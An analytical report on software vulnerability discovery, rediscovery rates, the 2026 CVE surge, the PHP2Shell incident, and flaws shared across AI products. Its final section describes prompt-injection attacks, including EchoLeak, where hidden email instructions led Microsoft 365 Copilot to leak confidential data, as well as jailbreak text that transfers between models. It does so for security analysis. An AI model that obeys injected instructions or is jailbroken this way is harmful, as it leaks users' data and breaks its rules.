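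A program can be running out of flaws that one method can find while still holding hundreds that a better tool can find. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD dates from about 1999, so it was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Firefox had apparently been improving for a decade when Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it in two weeks, according to Pesoli and colleagues, and Mythos Preview then found 271 bugs for a single release. The two Firefox searches didn't involve equal effort, so the gap between 22 and 271 doesn't measure how much better the newer model is.

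### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Another way to tell whether flaws are sparse is to see how often people find the same ones. Suppose a program has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and two people working independently find k each. Each flaw that the first person finds has a k/N chance of being among the second person's. Since the first person has k of them, the expected number in common is

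k × k/N = k²/N

If two searchers each find 100 flaws at random in a program with 1,000, they can expect to have 10 in common. If the program has 100,000 flaws, the expected number in common falls to 0.1, and about nine times in ten they will have none.

Now suppose one of them is a defender who fixes every flaw she finds, and the other is an attacker. Her fixes remove 10 of his 100 flaws in the smaller program and almost none in the larger. Keeping a flaw secret instead is less risky in the larger program, where the chance that he has it too is 0.1%, compared with 10% in the smaller.

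Independence is a doubtful assumption, and people challenged it as soon as Rescorla's paper appeared. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, other people were very often likely to find the same bugs he did, because experts in a field tend to think alike. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

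AI strengthens Simon's objection, because people everywhere can now search with the same model or closely related ones. Suppose that a certain model easily spots 1,000 of the larger program's 100,000 flaws. A defender and an attacker both use that model, and each finds 90 of the easy flaws and 10 of the others. They can now expect to have about eight flaws in common (90²/1,000 = 8.1) instead of 0.1. If the defender fixes the flaws she found, she can expect to remove about 80 times as many of the attacker's as before, and any flaw she keeps secret is about 80 times as likely to be one he also knows.

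This also means frequent rediscovery doesn't prove that flaws are sparse. Someone who knew only that the two searches had eight flaws in common might run the formula backwards and estimate that the program had about 1,200 flaws (100²/8.1), when it has 100,000. Fixing all 1,000 easy ones would protect very well against attackers with that model, but it would do little against someone with a different method or next year's model.

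Estimates of rediscovery rates differ by a factor of about three. The 5.7% a year that Lbath and colleagues cite comes from a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. If the rates are constant over the year, the RAND figure is equivalent to about 1.4% over 90 days and the *Taking Stock* range to about 4% to 5%.

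The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. RAND had access to about 200 exploits held by a private group and checked whether the flaws behind them had since become public. This method misses cases where someone else found the same flaw and also kept it secret. The sample also favours well-hidden flaws, because flaws that many people can find don't stay in a private collection for long. Herr and his colleagues used bug records from popular software such as Firefox, Chrome and Android. Many people search this code, often for a reward, and the records show when two of them report the same flaw. RAND's rate is probably the better guide to exploits held by governments or brokers, and Herr's higher rate to flaws that researchers report in popular software.

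Both estimates predate AI models that can find flaws on their own, and there is no comparable figure for flaws found with them. A constant rediscovery rate is also a simplifying assumption. Rediscoveries may cluster after a new model is released, when many people use it to search the same code. The PHP flaw that three parties reported in October 2026 shows that this can happen, and someone was trying to exploit it before its embargo ended. One case can't establish a rate, but Linux maintainers already ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public, which makes sense only if they expect others to find it soon.

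### Why more searching may help attackers first

If flaws are finite, attackers may gain at first as both sides put more effort into searching for them, but the advantage should eventually shift to defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made this argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) and called the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In a simple version of the argument, attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of a program's flaws, and defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and the defenders haven't, which happens with probability p × (1 − p). As p increases, this probability rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls.

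| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, and chance of at least one, in a program with 10 | The same in a program with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 (9%) | 10 (near certain) |
| 10% | 0.9 (61%) | 90 (near certain) |
| 50% | 2.5 (94%) | 250 (near certain) |
| 90% | 0.9 (61%) | 90 (near certain) |
| 99% | 0.1 (9%) | 10 (near certain) |

When flaws are hard to find and the attacker and defender each find 1% of them, a tenfold improvement in both sides' tools gives the attacker about nine times as many usable flaws. When each side already finds 90%, improving to 99% eliminates most of the attacker's usable flaws.

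The table also shows that the attacker's chances depend heavily on how many flaws the program has. If it has ten, defenders who find 99% of them usually leave the attacker with none. If it has 1,000, finding 99% almost certainly leaves him at least one, and defenders would have to find more than 99.9% to cut his chances to 50%. Rescorla cites a similar, older argument by Ross Anderson that when a system has many flaws that are each hard to find, the attacker has the advantage because he needs only one.

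Real defenders don't fix everything they find. If they fix only a quarter, the attacker's supply of usable flaws in the larger program rises from 98 when both sides find 10% of the flaws, to 438 at 50%, to 698 at 90%. In this model, the later phase, in which more searching helps defenders, arrives only if they fix more than half of what they find.

Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that large search programmes sent them in bulk, though some reports were recent and may still be fixed. Smaller programmes that selected their reports carefully got 58% to 94% fixed. Companies that repair their own code may therefore be past the turning point, while volunteer projects with large backlogs probably aren't.

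If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, their discoveries will overlap more than the table assumes. This should help defenders, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has. Defenders can also search first, as Project Glasswing's partners did, but both advantages depend on the flaws being repaired.

### The surge of 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 published flaws (CVE records) from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October and was still climbing when their data ended.

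Two thirds of the increase came from six of the organisations that issue records, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, so changes in how a few of them work could explain part of it. But records rose for every class of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest issuers. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8 times, while those from outside researchers and bounty programmes grew 1.6 times. This suggests that owners of code have gained the most from the new tools so far.

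AI's contribution to the rise is harder to measure. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, which is 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's records. The real share of flaws found by AI is probably higher, since few records list any tool.

Many of the new discoveries are serious. The share of records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Among flaws in code that researchers could date, severe ones at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often per month in that period as in 2025. Researchers could date the code for most Linux kernel records but only 2% to 3% of the rest, so this figure leaves out much of the world's software. Most of the increase followed the general rise in records, though old flaws' share of the dated records also grew by six to nine percentage points.

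Searchers with better tools are finding many serious flaws in old code, so the supply was not nearly exhausted, and there is no sign yet that it is running out. But a successful clean-up would also produce numbers like these at the start. Suppose there were 200,000 findable flaws and people found 40% of those remaining each year. They would find 80,000 in the first year, 48,000 in the second and 28,800 in the third. If there were 20 million flaws and people could find 80,000 a year, they would go on finding 80,000 for decades. The two cases look the same in the first year, and 2026 is the first year of this kind of searching on a large scale, so the numbers can't yet distinguish between them.

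Lbath and colleagues include a scenario in which the surge peaks and the discoveries credited to AI then halve every 10 to 24 months. The timing of the peak comes from three practitioners' expectations, so the scenario illustrates the optimistic view but doesn't test it. A better test would be to search the same code repeatedly with the same model and budget, fixing the flaws after each round. If each round found fewer flaws, that model would be running out of flaws it can find. If a newer model then also found few, the code would probably have few left. Lbath and colleagues also ask people who search with AI to publish how many targets and reports their results come from, which would supply some of the information about effort that researchers have lacked since Rescorla.

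### New code brings new flaws

Even a complete search of today's software would miss the flaws in code that people write later. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 flaws that Ozment and Schechter traced came from code that developers added or changed during the study. Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Firefox improved over time even though their newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Both improved because people removed old flaws faster than new ones came in.

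AI could upset that balance by making code much easier to write. If it doubles the amount of new code, the number of flaws per line has to halve to keep the inflow the same. Suppose a project gains 100 flaws a year and its developers remove 20% of the stock each year. The stock settles at 500, where removals equal the inflow. If AI doubles the removal rate to 40% but triples the inflow to 300, the stock settles at 750. The developers would then be fixing three times as many flaws each year, but their software would be less secure.

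Faster patching can add to the stock of unknown flaws as well as reduce it, because repairs are new code. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which failed to remove the flaw completely, and a benchmark on which a language model introduced new vulnerabilities while repairing software. Neither result measures how often such failures occur when an expert reviews an AI-written fix before release.

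Developers could also introduce fewer new flaws. Some programming languages prevent most memory errors, and as Google shifted new Android code to them, these errors fell from 76% of the platform's flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. AI may make it easier to write in those languages, and developers can have a model search new code before anyone runs it. Flaws they catch at that stage never reach users, so developers have nothing to disclose and attackers have no old version to find them in.

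## How one flaw in shared software exposes many systems

If developers miss a flaw before release, every system that runs the code may be at risk. The argument's third premise is that a flaw in a widely shared component can therefore endanger many organisations at once. Security researchers were debating this long before AI could find flaws. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, gave them a very large case to study.

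### The monoculture argument

In 2003, Daniel Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They described the world's computers as a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of identical plants. They argued that when nearly every computer runs the same operating system, an attack that works on one works on nearly all. They criticised Microsoft for tying its products together so closely that customers found it hard to leave, and they wanted governments to insist on more variety in the systems they relied on.

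Using a variety of software mostly changes how the harm is distributed. Suppose 1,000 hospitals all use one library to unpack files, and attackers find one serious flaw in it each year. Once a year, all 1,000 hospitals are vulnerable at the same time. If the hospitals were split evenly among ten libraries, each with one serious flaw a year, there would be ten flaws a year, each exposing 100 hospitals. The yearly total would still be 1,000 exposures. For catastrophic risk, the distribution matters more than the total, because when 100 hospitals are in trouble, the other 900 can take their patients.

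The usual reply is that shared software is easier to fix, because one team can write one repair for everybody, and that more people examine it, because companies that depend on the code have a reason to help search it. If the maintainers of the ten libraries pooled their work on a single one and cut its serious flaws to one every five years, the average would fall from 1,000 exposures a year to 200. But all 1,000 hospitals would still be vulnerable together when that flaw came. The reply is therefore more convincing about average losses than about the risk of one enormous event, and it assumes that somebody actually examines the code.

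Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could make a program run outside code by getting it to log a certain line of text. Software companies had built Log4j into so many products that many customers couldn't tell whether they had it. *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse* (2026) notes that only a handful of volunteers maintained the library, in their spare time. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, but it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more.

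### Counting exposed systems

News of a serious flaw usually comes with the number of systems that run the product. The number that an attacker could use the flaw against is smaller:

exposed systems = installed systems × share affected × share reachable × share still unrepaired

Suppose, with invented figures, that a product runs on 10 million systems and 40% of them have the affected version and settings. An attacker can reach 25% of those 4 million systems over the internet, and half of the 1 million reachable systems don't have the fix installed. The flaw then exposes 500,000 systems, or 5% of the original 10 million.

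The number of installed systems depends on what is counted. One server can host hundreds of websites, so a count of websites may be far higher than a count of machines. A scan can also miss copies hidden inside other products. The flaw may affect only systems with a particular version or setting. Some affected systems may be unreachable from outside, for example if the flaw is in an administration page that opens only from inside the office network. The share still unrepaired changes every day as owners install the fix, so an exposure figure means little without a date.

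The share of systems that are reachable and the share that are unrepaired may also be related. An owner who leaves an administration page open to the internet may also be slow to install updates. If 80% of the reachable systems in the example are unrepaired, the flaw exposes 800,000 systems, even if the average for all owners is 50%.

A system can be exposed without anyone having broken into it. The Hacker News' *Exposed Hacker Server Reveals WP-SHELLSTORM Backdooring Thousands of WordPress Sites* (2026) describes a criminal group that accidentally left its server open, which let researchers read its records. The group's target lists named more than 1.4 million websites. One research team found good evidence of compromise at 25,195 sites, and another counted just over 5,700 backdoors that still worked.

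The group's success rate varied so much from flaw to flaw that no fixed percentage can be used to estimate the number of victims from the number of targets. It tried a flaw in Joomla, a system for building websites, on more than 560,000 targets and got into 77, or about 0.01%. With a flaw in Breeze, a plugin for WordPress, it claimed to have got into over 17,000 of some 45,000 targets, or about 38%, although that attack works only if the owner has switched on an optional setting.

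### How researchers found PHP2Shell

PHP runs on web servers, where it handles logins, orders and forms and helps build the pages visitors see. According to The Indian Express (2026), roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP.

Both flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, come from how PHP handles fatal errors. When PHP runs out of memory or hits another fatal error during a request, it abandons the work and starts cleaning up. This can leave behind half-finished data, or references to memory that PHP has already released, which later code may use as if they were valid, according to the advisory in PHP's *News Archive* (2026). An attacker who causes the failure at the right moment can run commands on the server without logging in.

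The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the language, had known about part of the problem for two years. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) details the foundation's post-mortem. In 2024, a developer working through the results of an outside security audit found signs of the memory problem. Nobody knew how to exploit it, so other flaws took priority. Each proposed repair also had drawbacks. Some might have broken existing programs or let attackers crash servers, and others required changes to extensions that other people maintained. The security team couldn't reach a consensus, and the work stalled. The foundation has since called this a "structural failure". It has one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026).

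In 2026, researchers using AI found ways to attack the weakness. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for finding and fixing flaws. On 11 August it reported a way to run commands on a server remotely, and OpenAI identified the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. The public did not learn of this until October.

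Accounts differ over exactly which flaw each party found, but they agree that Calif and Wiz worked separately. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own agent. Using the same model may have made the two teams more likely to find the same weakness.

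Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that showing that the flaws could be exploited took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Wiz and OpenAI both have products to sell, but their claim fits the history, since people had known about the weakness for two years without finding a practical attack. Human skill still mattered. A person decided where Calif's model should look, the security consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Once the flaws were public, a team at the startup Tolmo built its own working exploit in under 24 hours, which one of its researchers said would previously have taken several weeks.

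### The leak and the shutdowns

The repair took about two months. The Indian Express cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repair involved nearly 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of code. The foundation planned to publish the fix and the details together on 22 October.

News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, when their CVE identifiers began circulating online with an incorrect severity score. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a self-employed consultant who had posted them on a forum later apologised, explaining that a contact had said there was no embargo. The PHP team moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. About half an hour after the team announced the new time, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working.

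Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, gives a timeline of that night in *PHP2Shell*. It saw the first scanning tool named after the flaws at 03:59 UTC, roughly eight hours after the video appeared. Embargoes are fragile when many parties know the secret, and at 07:41 the software supplier Chainguard broke this one by publishing repaired software more than six hours early. Attackers then had a chance to study the fix while most defenders were still waiting for it. By the time PHP released its four fixed versions that afternoon, more than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after PHP2Shell.

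Someone may have known even earlier. On 17 October, four days before the fix, an Amazon honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks, logged an attempt to exploit the flaws. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon could not explain how the attacker had learned of them. The foundation's executive director, Elizabeth Barron, said that nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix came out. Both accounts can be right if she meant successful attacks. CISA's definition of exploitation includes failed attempts against decoys, so by that definition it had begun by 17 October.

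Security agencies advised anyone who couldn't install the fix at once to take affected systems offline, and many organisations did so on 21 October. The Indian Express lists services run by Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that were taken offline as a precaution. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely for the same reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own guidance.

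Much of the disruption in those first days therefore came from defenders. It still did harm, because people who need a government service can't use it while the site is down, whatever the reason. But an owner can restore a site once it is fixed, whereas passwords an attacker has copied remain compromised until somebody changes them.

### How many systems were vulnerable

*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 119 million services running PHP. The scan could find only systems reachable from outside, so this number leaves out PHP on internal networks and already combines two terms of the exposure count, installed systems and the share reachable. PHP's maintainers considered every installation that served web requests to be at risk, which puts the share affected close to 100%.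 The exposure count then depends on the share still unrepaired.

Censys initially counted 45.7 million vulnerable services. That is roughly the number of PHP services that report which version they run, and hardly any of those can have had the fix on the first day. About 62% of PHP services don't report their version, so the other 73 million were not necessarily safe.

The known total fell to 34.4 million by 23 October (Root.cz, *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*) and to about 29.6 million by 30 October (Cybernews, *Could a website you trust be vulnerable to PHP2Shell?*). Owners upgraded about 4.3 million services on each of the first two full days, then the pace dropped sharply. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) put the original exposure at over 50 million servers and reported that more than half still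 lacked the fix.

These figures can be wrong in either direction. Linux distributors often patch an old version without changing its number, so Censys counts some patched services as vulnerable. After the news broke, many administrators also stopped their servers from reporting a version, which removed some unpatched services from the count. If none of the 60 million or more services that reported no version had been patched by late October, the total would have been around 90 million. That is an extreme assumption, because owners who hide a version number have probably thought about updating too.

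Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) reports a much smaller estimate from VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service: over 5.1 million servers running PHP, about 3.8 million of them with at least one vulnerable network port open. Part of the gap is probably because VirusTotal counted machines and Censys counted services, several of which can run on one machine. This difference would explain the whole gap only if each machine ran an average of 23 services.

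Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received support. One of its articles describes all of them as stuck on PHP 7 but also says that nearly 8% of installations ran version 5, so the 73% must cover more than version 7. The same article lists version 8.1 as still maintained, which PHP's own advisory contradicts. The safest reading is that roughly three quarters of installations were no longer getting regular updates.

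A week after the fix, about 74% of the services that reported a version to Censys were still running a vulnerable one. The 73% figure is close, but it counts unsupported versions, which owners can still repair. PHP's security team took the unusual step of publishing source-code patches for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, and other suppliers offered fixes for versions as old as 5.5. A repaired copy of 7.4 is still unsupported, so it belongs in the 73%. It may also wrongly count towards the 74%, because it may still report itself as 7.4.

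The columnist Dave Lee, in *PHP vulnerabilities*, called the episode the most significant victory so far for "the good guys" in the new age of AI and cybersecurity. The episode supports the traditional reply to Geer and his co-authors. One small group, with outside help, wrote a repair for most of the web, and about nine hours before the official disclosure, the network company Cloudflare already had filters protecting its customers, including those who pay nothing. But the same small group had left the weakness unrepaired for two years, and weeks after the release, tens of millions of services still lacked the fix. Because the code was shared, one team could write the repair, but thousands of hosting companies and individual owners still had to install it.

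Many of them also had to wait for a supplier, because PHP is built into other companies' products. Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026) reported on 22 October that Palo Alto Networks had confirmed the flaws were in every version of its firewall software and had no fixed release ready. Fortinet had ruled out 12 products, including the operating system for its main firewalls, but was still checking another 12. Cisco was checking 31 products and services and had not yet cleared any. While these checks continued, even careful customers might not have known whether they were at risk.

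The flaws in Palo Alto's firewalls affected only the web interface that administrators use to manage the device. Allowing access from just one dedicated machine lowered the severity score from 9.2 to 5.2, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* (2026). Most customers could therefore protect themselves before a fix existed by blocking outsiders' access to the interface.

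### Attempts, decoys and confirmed break-ins

Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the first 45 minutes after disclosure, and millions by the next day. The security firm Check Point found attempts at one in ten of the organisations it monitors worldwide, according to ETN's *PHP-hyökkäykset leviävät*. But many of the people scanning for the flaws weren't attackers. Fastly recorded about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third of the traffic was labelled as defensive. That share is uncertain because attackers could use the same label. As of 23 October, no security firm had confirmed a successful attack.

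Adel Karimi, a security researcher, provided the first confirmation of successful attacks. He had set up decoy servers with a vulnerable version of PHP, and on 24 October he found that attackers had run commands on three of them a total of 35 times. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding. Karimi had deliberately made conditions favourable to attackers, so his result shows that the attack can work outside a laboratory, but not how often it would work on an ordinary website. Two days later, CISA added both flaws to its known-exploited list and gave federal agencies until 29 October to deal with them.

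By then, attackers had already broken into real systems. The security firm Dream recovered an attacker's tools and logs from a campaign on 23 and 24 October, when other firms were reporting that nobody had succeeded. The attacker, whom Dream suspects of links to China, had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of Palo Alto firewalls. Palo Alto's researchers later verified the findings. Since Palo Alto had no fix on 22 October, its customers were probably still facing a zero-day when most of the web was dealing with an n-day.

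The campaign's own records show how quickly a large number of targets can shrink:

| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found on the internet | About 19,000 |
| Software version identified | About 5,000 |
| Vulnerable version, in the four chosen countries | 240 |
| Compromised | 24 |

Clubic's *PHP2Shell* gives these steps. The total is 25 in some reports, because the attacker also took over a management server inside one of the networks. The attacker stole login credentials from that network, which belonged to an organisation with links to the US government. The total is small partly because of the attacker's choices, since a criminal group with no interest in particular countries would have had more targets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*, Palo Alto put the affected devices at around 0.02% of its installed base.

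A few other claims of damage have weaker support. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said he knew of a ransomware group using PHP2Shell to get into organisations through Palo Alto firewalls. Palo Alto's researchers first said that attackers had used the flaws to breach a European government, then withdrew the claim because they couldn't confirm how the intruders had got in.

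About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls. Card had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation, though he noted that nobody can see the whole internet. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age that confirmed compromises usually come to light weeks or months later. The Dream case is a reason to take that warning seriously, because the attacker was already inside those networks while there was still no public record of break-ins. The evidence shows that tens of millions of systems were vulnerable at once, but not that attackers broke into more than a few dozen.

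One reason for the low number is that people compile PHP in many different ways, so an exploit for one server may fail on another with the same flaw. Howard Hughes, of the security company LRQA, told ITPro that for an exploit to work, the attacker needs to know how a particular build of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to discover remotely without crashing the program.

Firewalls of the same model and software version have no such variety. The attacker obtained Palo Alto's software, worked out the memory layout of nine versions and tested the exploit before using it. Even then, Dream told Cybernews, only about 10% of attempts succeeded (*China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*). Geer and his co-authors were right that an attacker can reuse work across identical systems, but for an exploit like this one, two systems are identical only if their compiled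 code matches.

Ordinary web servers may not keep this protection. Many run the same ready-made packages, and an attacker could prepare memory layouts for the most common ones, as Dream's attacker did for the firewalls. AI could speed up that preparation. Dream found signs that the attacker was already using AI, including hacking tools set up to run on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, and an installation of Anthropic's coding agent. By 29 October, the security firm Bitsight had found no ready-made exploit for sale that worked on every PHP server.

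## Flaws shared by widely deployed AI products

A company that adopts an AI assistant begins to rely on components that other companies also use. These components form three layers. The first is ordinary software, such as the servers that run the model and the gateways that pass requests to it. The second is the connections that let the product read email, search files or use other programs. The third is the behaviour the model learned in training, which is stored as billions of numbers, so engineers cannot correct it line by line as they can with code.

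| Layer | Does "zero-day" fit? | What counts as a fix | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Yes | A corrected version | Whoever runs the software |
| Connections | Yes for a particular route of attack, but the general weakness is already public | Blocking the route, or cutting off some data or tools | The operator of a hosted product, otherwise whoever set up the connections |
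| Learned behaviour | Poorly, because the weakness is a matter of degree | Retraining or filtering, which makes an attack fail more often | The operator of a hosted model, or each owner of a downloaded copy |

### Ordinary software around the model

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running AI models, accepted messages from the network without checking who had sent them. It then unpacked the messages with pickle, a standard Python tool that can run code hidden in the data it unpacks. Anyone who could connect to the server could therefore take control of it.

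Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024. Oligo's researchers then found nearly the same vulnerable code in products from Nvidia and Modular and in two open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied it from one project to another, sometimes whole files at a time. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a comment naming vLLM as its origin. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ.

Copied code is harder to repair than a shared library. When PHP's maintainers release a fix, it works for everyone who installs it, but Meta's fix did not fix vLLM's copy, which vLLM's developers repaired seven months later. A list of a product's components may not reveal the flaw, because the copied lines are part of the product's own code. Meanwhile, anyone who studied Meta's fix could have searched other projects for the same mistake, as Oligo did. Oligo published its findings in November 2025 (The Hacker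 News, 2025). At that time, SGLang's repair was incomplete and a Microsoft research framework had not been repaired.

Oligo showed that the attack worked on two of the products, but it didn't count vulnerable servers. It found thousands of network connections of the relevant type open to the internet, but only some clearly belonged to AI servers.

LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, shows how much damage a single shared product can do. It passes requests from a company's programs to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, and to do this it stores the company's access keys for all of them. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month, but automated systems may download it again each time they build a program, so it has far fewer users than that. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM deployments that anyone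 could reach over the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. The first two versions appeared on 24 March on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, and stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) reports three hours. The company behind LiteLLM believes the attack began when Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its releases, was compromised.

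Even by the longer estimate, the attack did a lot of damage in a short time. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

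In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces the second attack to May, when someone at the company accidentally put a master key in a public code repository. Staff quickly removed the key and noted that they needed to cancel it, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter an internal tool and found a login token that gave full control of the company's code. On 21 October, the attacker published a malicious release, which stayed up for less than three hours. About four and a half hours after data left victims' systems, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen cloud credentials.

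As far as LiteLLM could establish, neither attack used an unknown flaw in its product. Both relied on stolen credentials, but the damage still had a common cause: thousands of organisations trusted the same source for their software.

These attacks also complicate the usual advice to install updates quickly. In both cases, companies that automatically installed the newest version could receive the malicious one, while those that kept their systems on an earlier version were safe. LiteLLM normally requires approval for each release from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had let any two engineers approve a release instead, so that it could publish bug fixes faster. Wang notes that the attacker had enough access to remove the approval requirement anyway, so the change may not have mattered.

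LiteLLM has had ordinary vulnerabilities too. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) records the first attempt to exploit one of them, in April 2026, 36 hours after the flaw entered GitHub's main database of security advisories. A fixed version had been available for about a week, so this was an n-day attack. Clark saw no sign that the attacker had used any stolen keys. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that CISA had added a second flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. That flaw required a valid key on its own, but an outsider could run commands without one by combining it with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework LiteLLM depends on.

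At this layer, AI mainly changes what an attacker can steal, since one gateway may hold the keys to every AI service a company uses. It changes little about how flaws work or how people repair them.

### Connections to data and tools

An AI assistant receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has fetched as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or email, and the assistant treats them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to place text where the assistant will read it.

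The flaw that Clark saw attackers try to exploit in April came from a similar confusion. When LiteLLM checked a caller's key, it inserted the key into the text of a database query. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker could send a specially written "key" that the database would treat as part of the query. LiteLLM's developers fixed this by passing the key to the database separately, so that the database treats it only as data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data, because a request in ordinary language has no fixed form.

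Reddy and Gujral studied a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal confidential information by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot could send the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

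Aim Labs reported the flaw, named EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published the details on 11 June. The flaw received a CVE record and a severity score of 9.3. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything.

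EchoLeak was a zero-day in the ordinary sense until May, because Microsoft had no complete fix before then. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so this single flaw may have affected many organisations. That figure doesn't measure how many of them an attacker could have stolen data from, since the attacker still had to get an email to each target and wait for someone to ask a suitable question.

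The fix closed one route through Copilot, but Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". He argued that the same problem will recur in any system that combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete leak from a working product, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's account. Either way, the general weakness was public long before anyone found EchoLeak, so "zero-day" describes only the route through Copilot.

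Removing any one of Willison's three conditions would prevent this kind of theft, but each helps make the assistant useful. For example, an assistant that can't read messages from outside the company can't summarize a customer's complaint. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, so each customer can decide whether the protection is worth making the assistant less useful.

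### Weaknesses that different models share

Separate products may also fail together because their models learned similar behaviour. Developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Many products run modified copies of the same open-weight model. These are the most likely to share a weakness because most of their models' training was the same.

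In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that text designed to defeat the safeguards of openly available models sometimes also worked on commercial ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a public competition in which people tried about 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents to break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack.

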